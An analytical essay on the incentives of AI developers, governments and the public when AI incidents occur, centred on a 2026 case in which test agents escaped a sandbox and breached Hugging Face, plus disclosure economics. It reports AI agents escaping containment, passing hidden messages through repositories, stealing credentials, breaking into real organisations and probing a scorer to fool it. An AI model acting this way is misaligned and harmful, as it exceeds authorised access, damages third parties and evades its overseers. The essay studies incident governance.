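# Conflicting incentives of AI companies, governments and the public during an AI incident

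## What companies, governments and the public want when an AI system goes wrong

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operator authorised. The company that built the system usually finds out first. It then has to decide how hard to investigate, whom to tell, how much to say and whether to stop work. Governments and the public live with the results of those decisions without having taken part in them. An unusually full record exists for one case, that of July 2026, when AI agents on test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. (An AI agent is a model that acts by itself, running commands and using tools over many steps with little supervision.)

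### Who knew what in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. To see the models' full ability, its staff had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, to contain the agents. The agents could still fetch software packages through Artifactory, a service made by JFrog. They used it first to leave messages for each other and then to get out of the sandbox. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, and the rest from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

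| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory | One internal team at OpenAI sees some of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the internal network; on-call staff trace this to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | OpenAI's responders |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, rebuild it and report the flaw to JFrog; cyber tests resume on 7 July | OpenAI's responders; JFrog knows of the flaw |
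| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects an intruder; OpenAI does not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent and says it has told the police | Everyone knows of the attack, nobody of the attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack touched its data | No change |
| 19 July | An alert about odd activity leads OpenAI's staff to begin stopping ExploitGym | OpenAI knows of a problem in its own network |
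| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare findings | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it | Everyone |

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was the attacker. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face about replacing them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, but dates OpenAI's enquiry to Hugging Face a day earlier.

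Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* repeats a figure from the Wall Street Journal that circulated in the press. The ten days are counted from the attack. By OpenAI's dates, nearly all of that time was detection delay (the time from an event to the developer's discovery of it). The notification delay (the time from discovery to telling the affected party) was less than a day. A legal deadline for telling victims would therefore have helped Hugging Face little. Earlier attention to the signals of May and June might have helped a good deal, and OpenAI conceded that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

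### Incidents, near-misses and the two ways of telling

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must already have happened. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near harm. The broader definition is more useful for studying incentives, because a company has the most freedom to keep quiet about an event that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

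A control incident is an AI incident in which an agent, without being told to, breaks limits its operator set. The term comes from guidance issued on 16 October 2026 by three US agencies, the standards body NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency. They write "SI control incident", with SI for "super intelligence", because a recent executive order tells federal bodies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the definition excludes an agent that obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) contrasts control incidents, where the AI system is the source, with ordinary cybersecurity incidents, where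 the computer system is the target. The July 2026 incident was a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face and a control incident at OpenAI.

A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI plausibly had one on 8 May, when an agent that could not complete a spreadsheet task offline tried to get onto the internet by attacking Artifactory, and failed. Two months later, other agents successfully attacked Hugging Face.

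Notification means telling an affected party or an authority, usually in confidence. An affected party is any person or organisation outside the developer whose systems, data or interests the incident touched. Public disclosure means telling everyone. OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. The federal guidance also separates the two. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists reporting to agencies first, then, as a separate practice, sharing details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

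### Hidden knowledge and divided loyalty

Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each had information the other needed, a case of what economists call information asymmetry. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but could not tell which model had produced them, or whose model it was. OpenAI had the agents' own records but did not know whom they had attacked. Comparing a few credentials gave them most of the missing information within a day.

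After 21 July, OpenAI had the prompts, the transcripts and the history of alerts, which outsiders lacked, and it may have had no legal duty to report any of them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, listed the questions that outsiders could not answer that month: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressure the prompts put on the models, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. The answers affect how to interpret the event. For example, an escape from a weak sandbox calls for better engineering, while an escape from a strong one is more alarming evidence about the models. In August, OpenAI answered the question about earlier events, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company still had not published the prompt.

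The second difficulty is the principal-agent problem, in which someone (the agent) acts for another (the principal) whose interests differ, and the principal cannot watch closely enough to correct for it. "Agent" here means a person or organisation, not an AI system. The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the run need not stop were acting for OpenAI and, in a looser sense, for every outsider the AI agents might reach. Stopping would have delayed OpenAI's work immediately, whereas much of the harm from carrying on fell later on Hugging Face. There is no evidence in the record that the staff weighed it like that, and they may simply have misjudged an odd alert. Still, the decision was left to people whose employer would bear the delay from an unnecessary stop but might not bear the harm from wrongly carrying on.

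The same problem affects the search for facts. OpenAI wrote that it had outside counsel and that the technical experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were there to assist counsel. So some of the people best placed to reconstruct the event worked with lawyers whose duty is to the company, not to the public, which also needed the reconstruction.

### What each party stands to gain or lose

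People within a company want different things, so "OpenAI wanted" is a simplification. Managers have releases, contracts and a reputation to protect, but they also have reasons to disclose an incident. By 20 July Hugging Face held half the evidence, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the incident quiet for long, and disclosure can also serve as advertising. The statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) had a title about the two companies partnering, described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and encouraged security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI said it was publishing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened, which may have been a real motive alongside promotion.

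Managers may also prefer a rule that binds their rivals. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that volunteer information draw more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A company that volunteers information therefore has a selfish reason to want reporting required of all companies. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, including incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

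Investors lose money when a lawsuit or a halted release lowers the company's value, or when a problem they did not know about surfaces after they invest. They may therefore want the company to disclose its problems fully before they invest and to be discreet about them afterwards.

A company's lawyers worry that its first statement about causes can become an admission. The legal risk in July was real. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who the intruder was, and the security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Waiting for settled facts and narrow wording serves the company well, but it is less useful to people outside the company who need to know today which password to change.

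Safety staff can point to an incident as proof that their warnings deserved attention, but some of them may have designed the controls that failed. The researchers who run an evaluation want to finish it. Other employees have careers and often company shares to protect, which can conflict with their consciences. Arnold and Llerena observed that many of the sharpest public questions in July came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and said that both firms cared more about beating rivals than about safety, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

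Governments are at least as divided. A regulator wants the facts early and in full. A ministry or White House that promotes the domestic AI industry has reason to dislike news that slows it down. An agency that buys AI models wants to hear about defects but also wants the supply to continue. Security services want to learn what the models can do and may prefer that nobody else does. A government can also be the victim of an incident. In September, OpenAI said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites*, 2026).

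Schneier put the promoter's interest as a thought experiment: had the model been Chinese, the same break-in would have been an international crisis. Nobody can test that, but if he is right, the developer's nationality counted for more than the damage. Legislators have voters to think of as well. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) called it a mild concession to growing opposition to the industry rather than a path to regulation. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a disinterested observer either.)

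Affected members of the public need fast, specific notice. Users mostly want to know whether their data is safe and what to do. Hugging Face, for example, told its users to replace their access tokens. Researchers want far more detail than users need, including logs, prompts and transcripts, because they hope to learn what the next incident will look like.

Affected parties can have mixed motives too. Hugging Face was the victim, but OpenAI was also its customer, and it had an interest in promoting open AI models. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. He also supplied a friendly quotation for OpenAI's statement, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to cyber-capable models through its access programme. There is no sign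 of a bargain, but these ties make a victim's mild response weak evidence that the harm was minor.

### Where the interests meet and where they part

Companies, governments and the public all benefit from stopping harm in progress. None had a reason to object when, in the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that had been used as message boards. But the parties agree only once somebody recognises the harm, and in June the people who saw the warning signs did not recognise it.

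Even when all the parties behave well, they disagree about when to disclose an incident. Victims want to hear at once, investigators want to get the facts right first, and a software maker such as JFrog wants time to repair a flaw before attackers read about it. Early accounts can also be less accurate. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Outside researchers concluded in August that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

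Companies, governments and the public also have conflicting interests over blame and over how much detail to publish, since a log that helps researchers may also expose a trade secret or help an attacker. In its first statement, OpenAI emphasized the skill of the models and an unknown flaw in third-party software. Jake Williams, a security specialist cited by Tom's Hardware, called the episode a control failure because a model that could do these things was not fully contained. OpenAI also credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but readers did not learn until August how much the link to Hugging Face depended on the victim's own findings.

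The company's interest differs most plainly from everyone else's over whether to stop work. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after its staff found that agents controlled Artifactory. The longer pauses came only after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why delay is hard to read from outside

A company may stay silent because it does not yet know what happened or because it is hiding something. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July fits an innocent customer worried about its data equally as well as a company that suspected itself and wanted to find out how much the victim knew. The internal record favours the innocent reading, because the alert came two days after the enquiry and a company that already knew it was the attacker is unlikely to have offered Hugging Face credentials that Hugging Face had replaced. Nearly all of that record comes from OpenAI, though Hugging Face's staff took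 part in the exchange and could contradict a false account of it.

Senator Hawley wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) noted that the outside assessment he cited had not determined when OpenAI became aware. According to OpenAI, responders had linked the message board to ExploitGym by 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped its existence or importance. Some employees therefore knew about misbehaviour inside OpenAI's network while others did not. As far as the record shows, the company did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

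Without that kind of record, the length of a delay reveals little about its cause. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security vendor, gives two long delays from other cases: a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. The first delay was in detection, but the second could have come from slow discovery, slow notification or both. The reason for a late reply to a direct request can also be unclear. Members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August and received some of them on 31 August, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI may have been reluctant to share the logs, or it may have needed time to remove details that could help an attacker.

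Incentives can also leave a company honestly unaware of an incident. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is describing its own tool, but if it is right, part of the delay in detection came from earlier choices about what to monitor and did not require anyone to lie.

Those choices are among the first that an incident forces. Whether a company gains or loses by reporting affects all the decisions that follow, too. The company has to decide how hard to look and what to count as an incident, then whom to notify and how soon, and then what to tell the public. A government that learns of the incident has to deal with its own conflicts of interest. Somebody must establish what happened, and somebody must decide when work stops and when it may resume. Rules and arrangements made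 before the next incident will determine how many of these decisions the company makes alone.

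## Working out whether a company gains by reporting

### A test for a company that counts only its own costs

Suppose a company has found an AI incident that nobody outside knows about yet. If it reports the incident, it will lose an amount R, which covers damage to its reputation, lawsuits, and the time and money that an investigation takes. If it keeps quiet, there is some probability q that the incident comes out anyway, through a victim, an employee or a journalist. The company then loses R plus a concealment penalty P, which includes any fine for failing to report and the extra lawsuits and lost trust that follow from having hidden the incident. If the incident never comes out, the company loses nothing.

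On average, then, silence costs q(R + P). A company that looks only to its own costs reports when

R < q(R + P)

and rearranging this gives the smallest penalty that makes reporting worthwhile:

P > R(1 − q)/q

If reporting an event would cost a company $50 million and the event has a 20% chance of coming out anyway, silence costs the company $10 million on average before any penalty, which is $40 million less than reporting. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $50 million × 0.8 / 0.2, or $200 million, because the company expects to pay it only one time in five. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million if the chance of exposure were 50%, and $950 million if it were 5%.

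The fines in enacted law are far smaller. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents, a narrower legal category than AI incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. If R is $50 million and P consists only of the $1 million fine, a company gains by reporting only when q is above 50/51, or about 98%. With the $3 million fine for a later violation, the threshold is about 94%. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the $1 million fine makes reporting worthwhile only for a company whose cost of reporting is below $250,000.

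The fine is probably only part of P, since customers, investors and juries may punish concealment much more heavily than New York does. Still, if companies do report under the RAISE Act, the fine will explain little of their decision. A safe harbour (a legal promise of reduced or no penalty for those who report in good time and in good faith) lowers R instead, by reducing what a company loses by reporting.

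### Harm to outsiders, and other things the formula leaves out

The test ignores the people an early report would help. Suppose a prompt warning would let outsiders change stolen passwords and close the same security hole, sparing them $120 million in losses. With R at $50 million, q at 20% and P at $1 million, silence costs the company $10.2 million on average, so keeping quiet saves it $39.8 million. But outsiders lose $120 million, so silence is worse overall by at least $80 million. The true figure is probably higher because part of R is not a loss to society. Damages go to the victims, and customers who leave may spend the same money with a rival.

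Courts can narrow this gap by making the company pay for losses that a warning would have prevented. But they can do this only if the event becomes public, so the company discounts those payments by q as well.

A public report does not always reduce harm, because attackers can use it to exploit a flaw that hasn't been fixed. A company may therefore have good reasons to notify an affected party but not the public.

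The formula also oversimplifies how companies behave. Some managers will warn a victim because they think they ought to. Employees who learn that their employer hid a break-in may resign or talk to a journalist, which raises q. A company also deals with the same customers, regulators and evaluators year after year, and a reputation for honesty makes them more likely to believe it the next time something goes wrong. In the example, these considerations have to be worth more than $39.8 million to change the decision.

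A company is also more likely to be exposed the more incidents it hides. If it hides five, each with an independent 20% chance of coming out, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If one comes out, people are likely to look for others.

Other factors that the formula omits make silence more attractive. A manager who expects to leave next year may benefit from silence and be gone before the company incurs P. The formula also assumes that the company already knows about the incident, but a company that expects to lose by reporting has less reason to look for incidents.

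### When outsiders treat silence as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981, in work on what sellers reveal about their products, that silence fails even if nobody ever discovers the truth. In an AI version of the argument, four companies have each had an incident, and outsiders know this but not how bad each one was. If the facts came out, the damage to the companies' value would be $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million. If all four keep quiet, outsiders assume the average of $25 million for each. The companies with $10 million and $20 million incidents can improve their standing by publishing, so they do. Outsiders now assume an average of $35 million for the two that remain silent, so the company with the $30 million incident publishes as well. Outsiders can then infer that the last silent company had the $40 million incident.

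Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably, voluntary disclosure would make reporting laws unnecessary. It depends on the assumptions that companies can prove what they say, that publishing has no drawback for them beyond the bad news itself, and that outsiders know there is something to disclose.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens without that last assumption. Outsiders usually cannot distinguish a company that is hiding an incident from one that has not had one. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a given company has had an incident, with the four sizes of damage equally likely. They mark a silent company down by only 20% of the $25 million average, or $5 million. Even a company with the mildest incident does better by keeping quiet.

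The result depends on how suspicious outsiders are. Working the same example through for other levels of suspicion gives this:

| Chance that outsiders give to an incident | Incidents that companies publish | Incidents that companies hide |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | $10m, $20m, $30m, $40m |
| 70% | $10m | $20m, $30m, $40m |
| 90% | $10m, $20m | $30m, $40m |
| 100% | All (the worst-hit company gains nothing by silence) | None |

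At 70%, for example, outsiders expect a company with a $10 million incident to report it. They mark down any company that stays silent by about $19 million, slightly less than a company with a $20 million incident would lose by reporting it. In every row, companies report the worst incidents last. A rival's disclosure can also matter a great deal, because people who learn that one laboratory's test environment leaked will think it more likely that another's did.

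Dye assumed that outsiders reason correctly about silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and a second player then acted on what they had learned. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected the second players to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many of the second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A column on the economics site VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

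The public lacks repeated feedback on AI incidents, since nobody learns from an incident that stays hidden. But the result probably applies less well to security researchers, rival engineers and specialist reporters, who are suspicious because of their work and see more of the incidents that do become public.

### What share prices suggest

R and P are hard to observe directly, but share prices give a rough idea of them for an older problem, cyberattacks on companies. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld. An attack counts as withheld if the company knew about it for at least two days and said nothing before an outsider discovered it. The sample covers 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015, of which companies disclosed 143 and withheld 47. In the other 86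 cases, an outsider revealed the attack and the company treated it as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to investors.

In the same study, after a company disclosed an attack, its shares fell relative to the market by an average of 0.3% within three days and 0.7% within a month. After an outsider revealed an attack that the company had withheld, they fell by 1.5% and 3.6% over the same periods. Attacks that companies called immaterial had no detectable effect on share prices.

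This fits Dye's theory that companies publish mild news and hide the worst. Withheld attacks also scored slightly higher on a severity index (4.9 against 4.3 on a scale of 0 to 10). The chance of exposure seems to matter too, since about 14 financial analysts followed the average company that disclosed, compared with about 10 for the average one that withheld.

The authors used the two monthly falls to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses an attack. In Dye's model, a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when its loss from the attack equals the amount by which investors mark down silent companies. This threshold is the probability that a silent company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice the average disclosed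 loss, or 1.44%. Dividing that by 3.56%, the average fall for withheld attacks, gives 40%. By this estimate, managers disclose an attack once investors think there is a 40% chance that one has happened.

That 40% measures suspicion, so it should not be used in the reporting test as q, the chance that the event comes out. It is also uncertain, because without the assumption about even spread the same data support only a minimum of 20%, and the fall after voluntary disclosure is too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

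Some of the larger fall after exposure reflects the damage itself rather than a penalty for concealment, because withheld attacks were also worse. When the researchers allowed for damage, using estimates that 38 companies had published, withholding was still associated with an extra fall of about 2.3%. They then tried to remove the effect of companies choosing which attacks to hide by comparing companies incorporated in states with strict and lax notification laws. The extra fall disappeared, but this method is limited because the state laws predicted withholding only loosely. Companies withheld 12% of attacks in the strict states and 19% elsewhere. It therefore remains unclear whether investors punish concealment itself.

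The evidence on timing is also mixed. Companies that waited two weeks or more and then disclosed an attack themselves did no worse than companies that disclosed sooner. But when an outsider revealed an attack that the company had known about for more than two weeks, the company's shares fell by 4.8% over the following month. These groups contain only 20 and 30 attacks, so the numbers are rough, but they would give a company reason to think it can delay disclosure as long as it discloses the attack before an outsider does.

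The risk of lawsuits can push a company toward silence or toward disclosure. Amir, Levi and Livne thought that fear of lawsuits was probably the real reason for much of the silence, since disclosure leads to them almost automatically. Yet companies in high-tech industries, where lawsuits over bad news are more common, made up 22% of the companies that disclosed attacks and only 9% of those that withheld them. A company that expects to be sued anyway may prefer not to have hidden anything. Or high-tech companies may be better at discovering attacks early.

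Managers' own money seems to matter as well. Companies whose top executives held more stock and options than the median withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% for the rest. In follow-up work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld attacks. Managers were less likely to trade before disclosure when state law clearly required them to report. So silence that appears to protect shareholders can also let managers sell their own shares to buyers who don't know about the attack.

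It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI incidents. The sample excludes attacks that were never made public. It also covers only listed companies, so it fits Google and Meta better than an unlisted developer. In most data breaches the company is a victim, whereas in a control incident its own product is the intruder, which could make R much larger. The share-price falls may also be temporary. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that the market reacted only briefly to a company's first disclosed hack, though effects on company policy continued for up to five years.

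Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* makes the common argument that the market has historically punished AI companies for disclosing the misuse or weaknesses of their products, through lower valuations, regulatory scrutiny and damaged reputations, while silent competitors go unpunished. The share-price evidence gives little support to the claim about valuations, since investors barely reacted to voluntary disclosure. But the companies that chose to disclose had milder news to begin with, and share prices are weak evidence of how much regulatory scrutiny a company would have avoided by keeping quiet.

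### The disclosures of July to September 2026

Between July and September 2026, four large AI developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's case came first, and the others all involved Irregular, a security firm based in Tel Aviv that runs tests for several AI companies. (OpenAI had incidents in Irregular's tests as well, apart from the attack on Hugging Face.)

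The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Irregular said that the fictional company's name matched a real internet domain because of human error, and that some test environments accidentally had internet access. As a result, models looking for the fictional company found real companies.

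| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When the developer learned of them | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

Meta's case falls between Anthropic's and Google's. 24 Chasa's *ИИ "Джемини" е проникнал в 3 компании при тестове за сигурност*, a Bulgarian report based on news agencies, says that Meta acknowledged a break-in of its own after Anthropic's disclosure. It does not say when Meta found out, so it is unclear how long Meta stayed silent.

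OpenAI's disclosure is the easiest to explain, because even a company with no scruples would have made it. Hugging Face held half the evidence, so q was close to 100% and staying silent could only have added P to R.

Anthropic had more choice about whether to report. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to review its own tests. It went through 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, three in total. In the most serious case, Claude took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic told Irregular and tried to reach all three organisations on 27 July, and it published its findings three days later. The two organisations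 it reached had not noticed anything.

Unravelling explains part of this. OpenAI's announcement made outsiders more suspicious of every developer that ran similar tests, and Anthropic had milder news than OpenAI. In its post, Anthropic contrasted the two cases at length, noting that it had found the incidents itself, that its models had reached the internet through an open path without exploiting a new flaw, and that its most recent model had stopped on realising that the target was real. A company with milder news gains by separating itself from worse cases. The post also included facts that reflected badly on Anthropic, such as that an older model had recognised a real target and carried on.

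Google's behaviour does not fit the unravelling theory well. In one of its three cases, the Gemini model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it used credentials it had found in public. Google said that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real, and that it did no damage. If this is right, Google had the mildest incidents to report of the three developers in the table, so the theory predicts that it would have been keen to publish. Yet it said nothing publicly for about seven weeks after learning of the incidents, and confirmed them only when a newspaper had the story. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) pointed out that Google was by then one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed such a breach.

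Google held that the incidents did not require public disclosure because the model's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped it, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. This resembles the claim that an attack was immaterial, which Amir, Levi and Livne found to be companies' most common reason for not disclosing cyberattacks. Google may well be sincere, and investors often seem to agree with such claims, judging by the 86 attacks that companies called immaterial. But researchers and regulators can still learn something about how models behave from a break-in that harms nobody, and shareholders are poor judges of what that information is worth.

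Google said it had made sure the three affected companies knew about the incidents, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Notifying affected companies and authorities therefore does not reliably lead to public disclosure, even though a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. The drawbacks of disclosing first were also visible by then. Within three days of OpenAI's announcement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the industry were pressing the company for a fuller account, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. In August, members of Congress were asking for OpenAI's internal logs while Google's incidents remained out of the news. OpenAI's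 incident was much more serious, so Google might have escaped that attention even if it had disclosed its own.

New searches explain the timing of the disclosures better than either unravelling or fear of exposure does. Anthropic did not discover its incidents until late July, so it could not have disclosed them in June. Its review and Irregular's follow-up also uncovered several developers' incidents at about the same time, because those incidents had the same cause. Anthropic contacted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. This sequence suggests that Google may have learned of its own incidents because of Anthropic's search, although the published dates do not prove it. The companies' disclosures may therefore owe a good deal to a single discovery at a shared supplier, even though they look from outside like a series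 of separate decisions to be candid.

The explanations are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic may have started its search because it wanted to know whether its models had done harm, or because it expected somebody else to find out soon. Either motive would have led to the same search on the same day. There is no public account of what Anthropic's managers discussed between 21 and 23 July, or of what Google's managers discussed in August.

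Better evidence of candour would be a company publishing an incident that outsiders were unlikely to discover. A few disclosures may qualify. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that on 20 July OpenAI described a separate incident, in which it had paused a model that escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to get into a small number of accounts on other services, in some cases during other tests. Anthropic later reported a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed.

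Each of these incidents had some chance of becoming public anyway. The GitHub post could have left a public trace, and the services whose accounts OpenAI's models entered may have had logs. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator that might have found it too. An incident that a company discovered and kept secret would not appear in this record, so the record cannot show how often companies choose silence.

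## Looking for incidents and deciding what counts as one

### Why a company may prefer not to look

A company can avoid having to choose between reporting an incident and hiding it by not looking for incidents. Suppose the company from the earlier example, which would lose $50 million by reporting an incident that has a 20% chance of coming out anyway, could search its test records for $2 million. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the records contain an incident, and that the company always obeys a law requiring it to report what it finds. Searching then costs it $27 million on average ($2 million for the search plus half of $50 million). Not searching costs it $5 million on average (a 10% chance that an incident both happened and comes out, times $50 million). The company therefore saves an average of $22 million by not searching, without breaking the reporting law.

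A company that is willing to break the law has less reason to avoid looking for incidents, because it can conceal what it finds. Knowing about an incident then adds only the risk of the concealment penalty P, which costs the company qP on average, or $200,000 if P is $1 million. Raising P gives the company more reason to avoid looking, up to the point where it would report anything it found. Knowing then costs it $40 million per incident, because reporting costs $50 million and ignorance costs $10 million on average. A higher penalty for concealment can therefore make companies report more of what they know but also search less.

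A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analyzed a general version of this problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). To illustrate their argument, suppose half of all products are safe and worth $100 to buyers, half are risky and worth $60, and even the maker can't tell which is which without a $5 test. If the law makes companies publish their results, buyers know that a silent maker hasn't tested, and they pay the average value of $80. A maker that tests gets $100 half the time and $60 the other half, which also averages $80, but it has to pay for the test, so no maker tests.

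If disclosure is voluntary, a maker can publish good test results and withhold bad ones. While buyers pay $80 for a product they know nothing about, a maker that tests gets $100 if the result is good and still gets $80 if it is bad, so every maker wants to test. Buyers then come to treat silence as a bad sign and pay only $60 for a product without published results. Makers still test, because they get $75 on average after paying for the test and only $60 without it.

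Polinsky and Shavell concluded that mandatory disclosure makes better use of what companies already know, while voluntary disclosure leads them to find out more, so either rule can be better overall. The difference disappears if companies must pay for all the harm they cause regardless of what they knew, because they then save no money by staying ignorant.

The argument only partly fits AI incidents. A developer that searches thoroughly and finds nothing has good news to publish, but outsiders may not reward it because they can't easily tell a thorough search from a superficial one. However, the argument leaves out one reason for a company to search, which is that it can stop AI agents that are still running before they do more damage.

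The usual reply to Polinsky and Shavell is to require companies to do a minimum amount of looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, companies have an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously. California's SB 53 comes close to this situation. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but largely lets them decide how to assess that risk.

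A minimum duty to monitor is also easier to enforce than a duty to report. An inspector can check whether a company keeps logs and runs monitors, whereas a concealed incident may never be discovered. If inspectors always noticed when a company failed to search for incidents, a fine of a little over $22 million would be enough to make the law-abiding company in the example search for them. Making an unscrupulous company report takes a penalty of more than $200 million.

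Inspectors would find it harder to judge how good a search was. OpenAI's monitoring alerted staff to the agents on 27 June 2026. A minimum duty would have to cover who reviews an alert and what they must do about it, as well as the monitoring.

### What later searches found

A first search can miss incidents. Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs found break-ins at three organisations but missed a fourth, from January. Four cases are too few to estimate a reliable miss rate, but they show that finding nothing in a single search is weak evidence that nothing happened. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police, on 18 July according to TechRadar. Anthropic's review came days later and did not find that either, perhaps because the company was looking for break-ins during cybersecurity tests.

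Outsiders found some of OpenAI's incidents before the company had said anything about them. Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, studied the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for security threats. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents using the service to get around limits on their internet access. The activity went back to at least 6 March, two months before the previously known incidents, with weaker evidence from November 2025. In the March case, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried a direct request, then a web-to-text conversion service, and when both failed, it embedded its own program in a web address. In May and June, agents on similar tasks tried to hack three public data providers,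 including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

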